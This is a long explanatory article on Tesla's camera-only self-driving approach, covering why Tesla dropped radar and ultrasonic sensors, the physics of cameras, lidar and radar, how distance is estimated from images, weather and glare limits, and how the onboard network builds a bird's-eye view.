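# Tesla's camera-only driving system: sensor choice, onboard computing and safety

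## Tesla's move to cameras alone and the sensors it gave up

Tesla sells electric cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a driver supervises. Since 2025 it has also operated a taxi service whose cars drive themselves. Both kinds of car locate the road and everything on it using only cameras, without lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors. This approach is called camera-only perception, and Tesla calls its version Tesla Vision. A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples rather than following hand-written rules, uses the images to estimate where the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians are. A computer in the car runs the network many times a second.

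Most other developers of driverless cars use more kinds of sensor than Tesla does. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Amazon's Zoox combine cameras with lidar and radar, an approach engineers call sensor fusion. Tesla once did something similar, but it began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, against the advice of some of its own engineers.

### What each sensor returns

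A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells, and the camera emits no signal of its own. After a short exposure, the chip outputs a brightness value for each cell. Filters over the cells let the computer recover colour. The cameras on Tesla's 2019 cars had 1280 by 960 cells, about 1.2 million. An image of that size has enough detail to show lane paint, the wording of a sign, the colour of a traffic light and a brake light coming on.

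A camera image does not record distance. Each cell of the sensor records light from one direction, however far that light has travelled, so a toy car near the lens and a real car far away can cover the same cells. A computer has to work out the distance from clues, such as the familiar size of an object or the way it shifts from one frame to the next. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes an early camera-only system, 4-D dynamic vision, that relied on shifts between frames. The method was reasonable when the car was slowly gaining on traffic in its own lane, but dangerous when another car cut in sharply, because the system needed several frames to form an accurate picture. Modern networks use many more clues, but they still infer distance rather than measure it.

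Radar measures an object's speed directly. A car's radar sends out radio waves, usually at a frequency near 77 gigahertz, and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and the change in its frequency gives the closing speed, because an approaching object compresses the waves it reflects. The change is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the frequency of the outgoing wave and c the speed of light. For a car closing at 30 metres per second, the change is about 15 kilohertz, which the electronics can detect without tracking how far the car moves. Radio waves at this frequency also pass through fog and dust much better than light does. A forward radar can also detect a vehicle hidden behind the one in front, using waves that pass under the nearer vehicle.

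Radar captures little detail. Older automotive radars returned a short list of reflections, each with a distance, a speed and a rough direction, but little information about shape. The strength of a reflection also depends on the material, since metal reflects radio waves strongly while wood and plastic let much of the signal through.

Lidar applies the same echo principle to laser light, usually infrared. The unit fires a short pulse in a known direction, times the reflection and calculates:

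distance = speed of light × time / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. A pulse that returns after about 667 nanoseconds has travelled 200 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 100 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

The unit repeats the measurement in many directions, hundreds of thousands of times a second or more, to build a point cloud, which is a set of positions in three dimensions. Because a laser beam is narrow, the point cloud shows the outline of a kerb or a pedestrian far more sharply than radar can. Lidar also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. It does not record colour, so it cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Fog and heavy rain scatter its pulses.

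An ultrasonic sensor uses sound too high for people to hear. Sound travels through air nearly a million times slower than light, so the echo from a wall two metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return. The range is short, around five metres on the first Teslas to have these sensors. Each sensor returns little more than the distance to the nearest object in front of it, which is enough for parking.

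### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much a sensor failure matters depends on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road throughout and take over when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system drives until it asks the human to take over. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as one city or certain weather, and must handle its own failures.

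Tesla sells its customers Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Tesla says the basic one, Autopilot, is "intended for use with a fully attentive driver". The more capable one is Full Self-Driving (FSD). The version for owners is now called FSD (Supervised) and has the same requirement.

Suppose low sun washes out the forward camera as the car approaches a stopped truck. With driver assistance, a human driver is also watching the road and can brake. A driverless car has only its own equipment. Its degradation detection software must notice that the camera's images are no longer usable, and the car must then slow down or stop safely using whatever information it has left. If every sensor is a camera, the same glare may affect several of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

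The human driver is a less dependable backup in practice than in theory, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it. In late 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, was examining at least 12 accidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had driven into parked fire trucks, police cars and other emergency vehicles. The accidents killed one person and injured 17, according to a New York Times investigation that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

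### How the sensors came and went

The equipment that Tesla put into new cars changed in five steps between 2014 and 2022.

| From | Cameras for driving | Forward radar | Ultrasonic sensors | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 1 | yes | 12 | Mobileye EyeQ3 |
| October 2016 | 8 | yes | 12 | Nvidia Drive PX 2 |
| April 2019 | 8 | yes | 12 | HW3, Tesla's own design |
| May 2021 (Model 3 and Y, North America) | 8 | no | 12 | HW3 |
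| October 2022 (phased in by model and market) | 8 | no | none | HW3 |

Tesla's first system relied mainly on a camera, with a chip from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of vision systems for cars. The radar confirmed what the camera had found and could not trigger emergency braking alone. Two people who worked on the project told the Times that Musk disliked the look of the radar in its open hole at the front of the car and had engineers cover it with a rubber seal. Some employees warned that the seal would trap snow and ice. Tesla did not test the design in winter weather, and customers later complained that the radar stopped working in winter.

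In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when Autopilot, which was driving his Model S, failed to recognise a tractor-trailer crossing the road ahead. Tesla later said that the camera could not distinguish the white truck from the bright sky. The car also had radar, but when the Times investigated, Tesla had still not publicly explained why the radar did not prevent the crash.

Tesla first responded by relying more on radar. Fowler (2016), in *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*, reported the change that September, four months after the crash. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla said it had intended radar only to supplement the camera but now believed radar could act as "a primary control sensor" with no visual confirmation. It called this difficult because the world looks so strange in radar. Musk said the new software would detect any dense obstacle, including moose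 and "even alien spaceships", and that Tesla believed it would have prevented Brown's death.

Mobileye and Tesla parted in the same year. Mobileye said that Tesla was pushing too far on safety, while Tesla said that Mobileye had backed away after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system. Tesla's next cars had an Nvidia computer and eight cameras that gave a 360-degree view. Tesla's October 2016 announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), was headed "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". Musk went further and claimed that the cars had everything they needed for Level 5. The Times found that this surprised the engineering team, some of whom thought the promise impossible to keep. The software was far behind the hardware. When Tesla switched on its improved Autopilot in February 2017, tests showed that it was using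 only one of the eight cameras.

Tesla still planned to use radar at this point and set out to build its own. In October 2016 it hired Duc Vu, a specialist from the parts maker Delphi, to work on the project. Vu left 16 months later after a dispute with another executive over wiring. Other members of the radar team then left too, and Tesla reclassified the project as research.

Tesla never put lidar in a production car. Its engineers had explored it, but at the company's Autonomy Day for investors in April 2019, Musk called it "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was doomed. At the same event, Tesla presented its own computer, HW3, and Musk predicted robotaxis on the road by the following year.

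Two years later Tesla began to give up radar too. On an earnings call in April 2021 Musk called it one of the last "crutches" that Tesla wanted to get rid of, as Claims Journal (2021) reported, and the following month Tesla began delivering North American Model 3 and Model Y cars without it. The Model S and Model X followed in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority, and Tesla made the change in other markets later. It also disabled the radar in cars already on the road. In cars without radar, Tesla capped Autosteer, its lane-keeping function, at 75 miles per hour or less until May 2022, and for a time it switched off Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park.

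Tesla next began building cars without ultrasonic sensors, in October 2022, and for a while buyers of these cars had no automatic parking or parking-distance display. Camera-based replacements arrived over the following two years. Tesla has continued to add cameras, including one in the front bumper from October 2025.

In June 2025 Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using Model Y cars with, at the start, a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Paid rides in the Cybercab began there in early September 2026. The two-seat Cybercab has cameras as its only sensors for driving and has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees a danger cannot steer or brake. That month NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for Tesla's certification that the car met federal safety standards.

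### Software and hardware in late 2026

Tesla is moving owners' cars from FSD v14 to v15. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) reported that V14.3.13, a minor update, was rolling out on 24 October 2026. FSD v15 reached the first early-access users over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, and Delgado's *Tesla convierte FSD v15 en algo parecido a GTA 6* (2026) reported that Musk had promised a wide release in December. The Cybercabs have used a version of v15 for unsupervised driving since September.

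Tesla says that v15 is better at spotting potholes, small animals and debris, and that it reduces critical interventions, when a driver has to take over to stay safe, 25-fold. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not published the earlier rate or the conditions behind it. Without them, nobody outside Tesla can check the figure.

The current computer is HW4, or AI4, which Tesla began fitting in January 2023. News18a reports that v15 will run only on HW4, and that HW3 owners have received v14 Lite, a reduced version of the previous software, which is probably their last major update. The Cybercab has a modified HW4 with more memory. Musk had announced a much faster successor, AI5, for the cars, but in April 2026 he said AI5 would go into Tesla's humanoid robots and data centres instead, and that AI4 was enough for driving.

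### Tesla's reasons

Musk's main argument is based on how humans drive. "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," he wrote on Twitter in October 2021, and he concluded that cameras and silicon neural nets were the way to build a machine that drives. Tesla's fuller argument, as reported by Electrek (2022), is that roads are designed for people who navigate by sight, so the best approach is to replicate human vision and the brain with cameras and artificial neural networks. Three people told the Times that, inside Tesla, Musk repeatedly said people manage with only two eyes and described the approach as "returning to first principles", a technology-industry term for setting standard practice aside and reasoning from scratch.

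In the same tweet, Musk also said that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced" the signal-to-noise ratio, the ratio of useful information to error.

Cost and appearance also mattered. Cameras are cheap, small and easily hidden in a car's bodywork, while the Times described the lidar units on Google's early test cars as being as big as buckets. At Autonomy Day, Musk called lidar expensive and unnecessary. According to four former members of the Autopilot team, he doubted that even radar was worth the trouble and cost of buying it from suppliers and fitting it into the system.

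The remaining reason is that cameras supply training data. A neural network improves as its examples grow in number and variety, and every Tesla on the road has cameras that can record them. Hundreds of employees have gone through short clips from these cars and marked the signs and objects the network should learn to recognise. Tesla said it removed radar first from the Model 3 and Model Y, which were its best-selling cars, because this would let it "analyze a large volume of real-world data in a short amount of time", as GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* quotes the company. Tesla says it also trained the part of v15 that interprets camera images on millions of internet videos.

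### Objections from inside the company

Most of what outsiders know about the internal argument comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to two newspapers because they feared retaliation. For a December 2021 article, the New York Times interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot over the previous decade. Some engineers had wanted to pair the cameras with radar and other sensors that worked better in heavy rain, snow and bright sunshine. Eight of the former engineers thought the comparison between cameras and eyes was deeply flawed. Musk and a senior Tesla lawyer did not answer the paper's questions. When Musk announced the removal of radar, he said Tesla had tested how this would affect safety, but he gave no details.

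Tesla's engineers were divided. Three people said that some sided with Musk, arguing that radar was not always accurate and that its data was hard to reconcile with the camera's. Specialists outside Tesla were also divided. Schuyler Cullen, who had led a team exploring autonomous driving at Samsung and was building a new kind of camera-based sensor at his own company, said, "Cameras are not eyes! Pixels are not retinal ganglia!" Amnon Shashua, the head of Mobileye, thought that cameras alone could eventually work, although other sensors might be necessary in the short term.

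In mid-2015 Hal Ockerse, an engineering manager with long experience in the car industry, proposed adding a backup chip and other hardware that would monitor Autopilot's physical components and take over if some of them suddenly stopped working. Musk rejected the idea because it would delay the project, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting. Ockerse left the company soon afterward.

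The second account, published in the Washington Post in March 2023, concerns the decision to drop radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises it. Some engineers were "aghast" at the plan and asked a trusted former executive how they might talk Musk out of it. They feared that without radar the cars would make basic perception errors when raindrops or bright sunlight obscured a camera, and that some of those errors would cause crashes. Musk was not persuaded. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the Post that crashes and near misses rose after the change.

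Musk was less opposed to radar than his slogans suggested. Around the time Tesla removed it, he told the news site Electrek that vision combined with very high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, "but such a radar does not exist". Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* repeats the remark and adds that by 2023 Tesla was including a high-resolution radar in its latest set of sensors. The Cybercab, which went into production in 2026, drives without one.

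## What cameras can measure: distance, detail and light

How far ahead a camera-only car can recognise a hazard depends partly on how many pixels the hazard covers. A pixel is one point of the image, recorded by one cell of the camera's chip.

### Pixels on a distant pedestrian

Light from a pedestrian's head and light from their feet cross in the lens and land a small distance apart on the chip. The triangle in front of the lens has the same proportions as the one behind it, which gives a simple rule:

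height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

The focal length in pixels depends on the width of the image and the angle the lens covers:

focal length in pixels = (image width / 2) / tan(angle of view / 2)

With a lens that covers 50 degrees from side to side, HW3's 1,280-pixel-wide image has a focal length of about 1,373 pixels, and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away is about 23 pixels tall. With the same lens, an image 2,896 pixels wide has a focal length of about 3,105 pixels, and the same pedestrian is about 53 pixels tall.

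HW4's front camera has the larger width. Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* lists its sensor at 2,896 by 1,876 pixels, although it marks the sensor's model as an estimate. Blogordie, an owner's blog, gives the same size for the front camera's recordings. Side and rear recordings are half as wide, but the car may save smaller images than those cameras capture.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car needs close to 100 metres to stop. If the system takes one second to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second (hard braking on a dry road), the car travels 30 metres before braking and 64 metres while braking, or 94 metres in all. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second every second, the total is about 142 metres. An HW3 car at that speed therefore has to recognise the pedestrian from an image about 23 pixels tall, or a smaller one if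 the road is wet. With HW4's sensor, the pedestrian's image is the same height at 226 metres.

A narrower lens also puts more pixels on a distant object, but it covers less of the scene. HW3 cars have a narrow-angle front camera for this purpose. HW4 cars don't have this camera and, according to Electrek, crop the larger image instead. The car's computer needs time and power to process the extra pixels.

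### Distance from apparent size

Turned around, the same rule gives distance:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height in pixels

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings from Germany. It assumes every pedestrian is 1.83 metres tall.

The calculated distance will be wrong if the system mismeasures the pedestrian's height in the image or assumes the wrong real height. At 100 metres, a one-pixel measurement error changes the calculated distance by about 4.3 metres when the pedestrian is 23 pixels tall in the image, and by about 1.9 metres when the pedestrian is 53 pixels tall. A 10% error in the assumed height makes the distance wrong by 10%, or 10 metres, and a better camera does not reduce that error.

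Errors of this size are common because people's heights vary. In *Perceiving Humans*, Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) calculated the average error in distance if a program assumed that every adult was the same height. They used measurements of 63,000 Europeans, among whom men averaged 178 centimetres and women 165. The expected error was about 1 metre at 20 metres and grew in proportion to distance, which implies about 5 metres at 100. A boy of 14 is only about 90% of his adult height, so the 10% error is realistic for him.

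The distance to younger children is even harder to estimate, and the error is dangerous because it makes them seem farther away than they are. A child 1.12 metres tall who is 30 metres away produces the same image height as a 1.7-metre adult at about 46 metres. *MetricPose* (2026) tested a simulated figure 1.12 metres tall at distances of up to 5 metres. At 5 metres, SAM 3D Body, an existing single-image program, had an average error of more than 4.2 metres. Further training on colour images reduced the error only to about 3.6 metres.

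The road surface gives another clue to distance. If the road is flat and the camera's height is known, the software can calculate how far away a person is from the point where their feet touch the ground, without assuming how tall they are. Adding this clue in the *MetricPose* test cut the error to 1.6 metres with the camera half a metre above the ground and to 0.8 metres with the camera at 1.2 metres. The method is less accurate at long range. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, feet 100 metres away appear only 19 pixels below the horizon in HW3's image. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimated distance changes by more than 10 metres.

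A neural network can learn to combine such clues, but it must still separate the object from whatever is in front of it. In one KITTI image that Onyenweaku and colleagues examined, the height formula gave a distance of 20.8 metres for a partly hidden pedestrian. A network that estimates the distance of every pixel gave 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface in that part of the image belonged to the object hiding the pedestrian. Such disagreements can help identify hidden pedestrians. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, a score based on the two estimates picked out the hidden one about 91% of the time.

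Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, points out that most single-camera methods must recognise an object before they can estimate its distance, so they work poorly on unfamiliar objects such as fallen cargo and road debris. Huang puts typical single-camera distance errors at 15 to 30%, with larger errors beyond 50 metres. These figures come from earlier work, not Huang's own tests, and Huang argues for a rival method that uses two cameras.

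### Distance from two views

Two cameras side by side record the same object at slightly different positions in their images. The difference, called disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away:

distance = focal length in pixels × camera separation / disparity in pixels

This method needs no assumption about what the object is. Its weakness is that disparity becomes tiny at long range, where a small matching error has a large effect. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, who work for the stereo-camera company NODAR, derive the size of that effect:

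distance error = distance² × disparity error / (focal length in pixels × camera separation)

If the distance doubles, the same disparity error causes four times the distance error. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) calculates that, with KITTI's cameras, a one-pixel disparity error means a distance error of 0.1 metres at 5 metres and 5.8 metres at 50 metres. By the same formula, the error would be about 23 metres at 100 metres.

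Good software can match images to a fraction of a pixel. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) measured a matching error of about a tenth of a pixel for Intel's depth cameras, which on KITTI's cameras would mean a distance error of 2.3 metres at 100 metres. Judging a person's distance from their height in a single view has an error of about 5% at every distance, because people's heights vary. With a full pixel of matching error, KITTI's two-camera method becomes less accurate than that beyond about 22 metres, but with a tenth of a pixel it remains more accurate to beyond 200 metres.

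Moving the cameras apart reduces the error too, but *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) notes that the car's width limits the separation to about 2 metres. Cameras that far apart are also hard to keep aligned on a vibrating car. In Huang's example for trucks, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A vehicle 200 metres away then has a disparity of 3 pixels, so an error of one pixel would put it at 150 or 300 metres. Tesla's forward cameras have little separation because they sit together near the rear-view mirror.

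### Distance from motion

A moving car can also estimate distance by comparing images taken by one camera at different times. At 30 metres per second, the camera moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second, more than the width of any car. *Depth from Camera Motion and Object Detection* (2021) estimates depth from how objects shift across the image and appear larger as the camera approaches.

The sideways shift is least useful straight ahead, where a driver needs it most. According to *Crafting Monocular Cues and Velocity Guidance for Self-Supervised Multi-Frame Depth Learning* (2022), the effective separation between the two views increases with speed but falls to zero at the centre of the image when the car is going straight. The image of a pedestrian directly ahead therefore grows but does not shift. In a tenth of a second, as the car goes from 100 metres away to 97, the image grows by about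 0.7 pixels on HW3 and 1.6 on HW4. Over a full second it grows by a clear 10 pixels on HW3, but by then the pedestrian is only 70 metres away and the car can no longer stop in time.

Dividing an object's height in the image by the rate at which that height is growing gives the time left before a collision, without requiring the object's actual size or speed. For a pedestrian whose image is 23 pixels tall and growing by 7 pixels a second, that time is 3.3 seconds.

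Distance is harder to estimate when the other object is moving. If a car ahead travels at the same speed as the camera, its image does not change, and software that treats the car as stationary would place it infinitely far away. *DORT* (2023) shows that many combinations of distance and movement produce the same change between two images. It therefore uses more frames and assumes that a vehicle keeps its shape and a steady speed. The assumption of steady speed is least accurate when the vehicle brakes suddenly.

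### Lidar's precision and how much of it driving needs

Lidar avoids these problems because it measures distance by timing a reflection. Huang gives its accuracy as centimetres, and the timing error does not grow with the square of the distance. But Jiang and colleagues calculate that a lidar with 4-nanosecond pulses cannot separate two surfaces less than 60 centimetres apart along the beam. Huang also notes that a lidar with 128 scan lines returns only a few points from a vehicle at 200 metres. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide would be about 28 pixels across in an HW4 image taken with the 50-degree lens. Lidar is much better at locating a distant object, but a camera may capture more detail for identifying it.

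An error of 10 metres in estimating a distance of 100 metres is usually tolerable. To stop from 30 metres per second within 100 metres, a car must slow by 4.5 metres per second every second. If the object is really 90 metres away, the figure rises to 5, which the brakes can easily supply, and the estimate improves as the car gets closer. Missing the object altogether is far more dangerous, and so is judging a child to be 46 metres away when the child is only 30 metres away.

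### Exposure, glare and dirt

During each exposure, a camera's cells turn photons, the particles of light, into electric charge. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres and blurs across about 10 pixels of HW3's image.

Each cell can hold only a limited charge. A full cell is saturated, which means that it gives the same maximum reading however much more light arrives. At the dark end, random noise drowns the signal. The ratio between the brightest and faintest light that a sensor can record together is its dynamic range, which engineers express in decibels:

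dynamic range in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(brightest / faintest)

Electrek lists the dynamic range of HW3's cameras as about 110 decibels, which is a brightness ratio of about 316,000 to 1. It lists HW4's as more than 120 decibels, or more than 1 million to 1.

A scene that includes the sun can exceed both. The midday sun is hundreds of thousands of times brighter than a sunlit road, and shadows are darker than the road. A low sun is dimmer, but it shines straight into a forward camera. Its disc is only half a degree wide and would saturate a patch about 13 pixels across on HW3's image. Scattered light affects a larger area. Some of the sunlight reflects inside the lens or scatters off smears on the windscreen, adding light to bright and dark areas alike. This reduces the contrast between them, even where no cell is saturated. A shorter exposure reduces saturation but also captures fewer photons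 from the shadows.

At night, the main difficulty is the shortage of photons. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a cell that collects 100 on average typically varies by about 10, or 10%, between exposures. For a cell that collects 10,000, the variation is about 100, or 1%. Headlights add light, but only over a limited distance.

Dirt on the glass blocks or scatters light before it reaches the sensor. Wipers can clear the windscreen in front of the forward cameras, but only on the outside. In January 2026 Tesla sealed the front camera housing because vapours from plastics in the cabin could cloud the view. Tesla warns owners that blocked cameras can impair driver-assistance features or make them unavailable, according to EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing*.

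### Fog, rain and dust

Fog removes contrast in two ways. Its droplets scatter away some of the light coming from an object, and they scatter daylight towards the camera from every direction. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, uses the standard formula for both effects:

brightness in the image = object's brightness × t + fog's brightness × (1 − t)

Here t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls exponentially with distance:

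t = e^(−β × distance)

The coefficient β describes how thick the fog is. *FogDrive* defines visibility as the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, β is 0.03 per metre, so an object keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 5% at 100 and 0.25% at 200.

Lidar light has to cross the fog twice. If the same fog weakens the laser as much as visible light, 5% of the pulse's energy remains after the round trip to an object at 50 metres and 0.25% after the round trip to one at 100 metres, on top of the usual weakening with distance. Droplets near the unit also reflect light back to it, and *FogDrive* shows these reflections cluttering the point cloud while the lidar's usable range shrinks sharply.

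Estimates of how much bad weather degrades lidar differ widely. *Perception Simplex* (2022) calculates that lidar's range falls to a tenth of its clear-weather value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. That is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that only the air limits range, whereas in clear weather the spreading of the reflected light limits it more. Huang cites a comparison in which lidar returned valid data for 20% of its measurements in fog and 40% in heavy rain, compared with 70% for two-camera systems in both conditions. On these figures, fog is a poor reason to add lidar to cameras.

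Radar is useful in fog because its waves pass through with little scattering. A 77-gigahertz radar wave is about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled the losses over 200 metres and found that fog had a considerable effect on lidar but hardly any on radar. Raindrops are closer in size to the radar wave, and in the same model rain weakened radar's signal more than lidar's, although neither lost much.

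| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Saturation near the light source, lower contrast elsewhere | Sunlight adds some background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Noisy images, range depends on headlights and street lights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Fog | Contrast falls exponentially with distance | Loss on both legs, false echoes from droplets | Little effect |
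| Rain | Drops on the glass, spray, lower contrast | Weaker and stray reflections | Some signal loss and clutter |
| Dust | Lower contrast, dirt on the glass | Lost reflections or false ones from the dust | Little effect |

### Tesla's direct photon count

To deal with glare and darkness, Tesla uses a technique it calls "direct photon count". An ordinary digital camera has an image signal processor, whose main job, according to 42how's *kill the isp teslas pure vision pathway makes a critical leap* (2022), is to translate the sensor's raw data into images people can understand. The processor fills in colours, reduces noise and compresses a wide range of brightness into one that a screen can display. Tesla instead feeds the raw readings to its neural network. These readings are measurements of charge, so they indicate the number of photons only indirectly.

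On a call with investors in April 2025, an analyst asked how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said that normal processing washes out the picture and adds noise, and that a Tesla can drive "pretty much straight at the sun" by skipping it. He also said the cars probably see slightly better than the average person in fog, but he did not address dust.

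The case for giving the network raw sensor readings is partly sound. A sensor with a brightness range of 1 million to 1 needs about 20 bits to record each reading in equal steps, while an ordinary picture has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels. Careful processing can preserve the most useful differences, but crude processing turns a range of bright readings into the same white and a range of faint ones into the same black. A network with the raw readings can still use the difference between a pale truck and the sky beside the sun, provided the sensor recorded it.

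The technique could also help somewhat in fog. If a network could detect an object with 1% of its contrast left instead of 5%, its range in the fog described above would increase from 100 metres to 154. Each further gain in sensitivity adds less range, because contrast falls exponentially with distance.

Raw readings cannot recover light that the sensor never measured. A saturated cell gives the same value with or without processing, and a lens covered in mud provides no image to process. A computer also cannot simply subtract the glare from scattered sunlight, because the glare varies randomly. If a pedestrian differs from the background by 50 photons per cell and glare adds 10,000, the glare alone varies by about 100, twice the difference the network needs to detect. Averaging over the cells the pedestrian covers reduces this noise, but it helps least with distant objects, which cover few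 cells.

The public evidence is limited. In May 2026 Musk posted two images of a street in strong glare, one washed out and one clear. The technology site KOCPC quotes him describing the clear one as a "photon count reconstruction". The images show that the sensor had recorded more than the washed-out picture displayed, but not how often the method works or how a good conventional image processor would have handled the same readings. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) reported favourably on the images but added that some HW3 owners still have trouble when the sun shines directly into the lens.

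Tesla has more data than it has published. In July 2025 it gave NHTSA a presentation on the technique that included data from low-visibility situations, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) it asked the agency to keep the marked material secret for competitive reasons. A year later, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA was still asking how much the technique reduces glare. It also asked which cars have the technique and how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. The request was part of an investigation of nine crashes in reduced visibility, and the reply was due on 12 August 2026.

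### The comparison with human eyes

In early 2025 Musk restated his argument from human sight, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site: "Obviously, humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes." Human driving does show that light alone carries enough information for a good driver to drive well in most conditions. Whether a Tesla extracts that information depends on its cameras and computer.

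HW4 comes close to the human eye in fine detail. A person with normal vision can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, or roughly 60 pixels per degree. With the 50-degree lens, HW4's image has about 58 pixels per degree and HW3's has about 26. People see this sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze and must keep moving their eyes, while the car's cameras cover every direction at once. Human eyes are only about 6.5 centimetres apart, so drivers judge the distance of far-off traffic mainly by its size, position and movement, much as a camera system does.

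The eye copes better than a camera with changing light. It works in anything from starlight to sun on snow, a range of more than a billion to one, although it cannot take in that whole range at once and may need half an hour to adjust fully to the dark. Unlike a fixed camera, people can also respond to glare by lowering the sun visor, shading their eyes or leaning sideways to look around a smear on the windscreen. Leaning also reveals a little more of what is behind an obstacle.

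The largest difference between a human driver and a camera-only car is in how they process what they see. Reza Hoseinnezhad, a professor of autonomous systems, objects in RMIT's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles* that comparing eyes with cameras overlooks the brain, which is expert at applying what it has learned in one situation to another. A person who has never seen a mattress on a motorway knows what it is and that it may slide. Computers may still learn to do the same, and networks have improved greatly, but counting eyes and cameras does very little to settle whether cameras are enough for driving.

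Human performance may also be the wrong target. EVKX points out that people crash, and Musk said on the April 2025 call that self-driving cars must be "meaningfully safer" than human drivers. Cameras could help meet that standard without matching the eye in every respect, because a computer does not get drowsy or look at a phone, and many crashes happen in clear weather to inattentive drivers.

Constant attention helps much less in fog. With 50 metres of visibility, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard on a dry road can stop in time from about 20 metres per second (73 km/h). A computer that reacts in half a second raises that limit to about 23 metres per second (83 km/h). Above that speed, a camera-only car can hit an obstacle that it had no chance to detect in time. To choose a safe speed, its software must recognise how far the cameras can see.

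## How onboard computers turn pixels into a driving decision

A Tesla's cameras send its computer a new set of images 36 times a second. The computer must use each set to work out what surrounds the car and decide how to steer, accelerate or brake. The next set arrives about 28 milliseconds later, and in that time a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 0.8 metres.

Tesla explained its method in most detail at its public AI Day events in August 2021 and September 2022. The software has changed since then, but the older version is easier to follow because it worked in separate steps, and engineers could inspect the result of each.

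### From separate images to one view

Suppose a cyclist is crossing a junction ahead from the left. The front wheel appears in a forward camera and the rest of the bicycle in a camera on the car's left side.

The network first processes each image separately to find features, which are numbers that record how strongly a visual pattern appears at each place. It does this mainly by convolution, in which the computer moves a small grid of weights, numbers learned in training, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under the grid by the matching weight and adds up the products. One grid might give a high total wherever the image has a vertical edge. Later layers apply the same operation to the results of earlier layers, so they detect larger patterns such as a wheel or a leg. Each layer detects many patterns, and engineers call the set of results for one pattern a channel.

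The network then combines the features from all the cameras into one map of the surroundings, usually seen from above. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of doing this into two groups. Methods in the first group estimate the distance to what each part of the image shows and place that part's features on the map at that distance. Because the distance is uncertain, many of these methods spread the features over several distances. If the network gives the cyclist's wheel a 70% chance of being 20 metres away and a 30% chance of being 22, it puts 70% of the feature's strength at 20 metres and 30% at 22.

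Methods in the second group start from the map. For each place on it, they look for the parts of the images that show that place. The simplest ones do this with geometry alone and assume that the road is flat. Newer ones use attention, in which the network learns where to look. Each place on the map has a list of numbers, q, that represents what the network needs to know there. Each region of an image has a list, k, that represents what the region offers. The network multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products to get a score, q·k. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

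share of region j = e^(q·kⱼ) / sum of e^(q·k) over all regions

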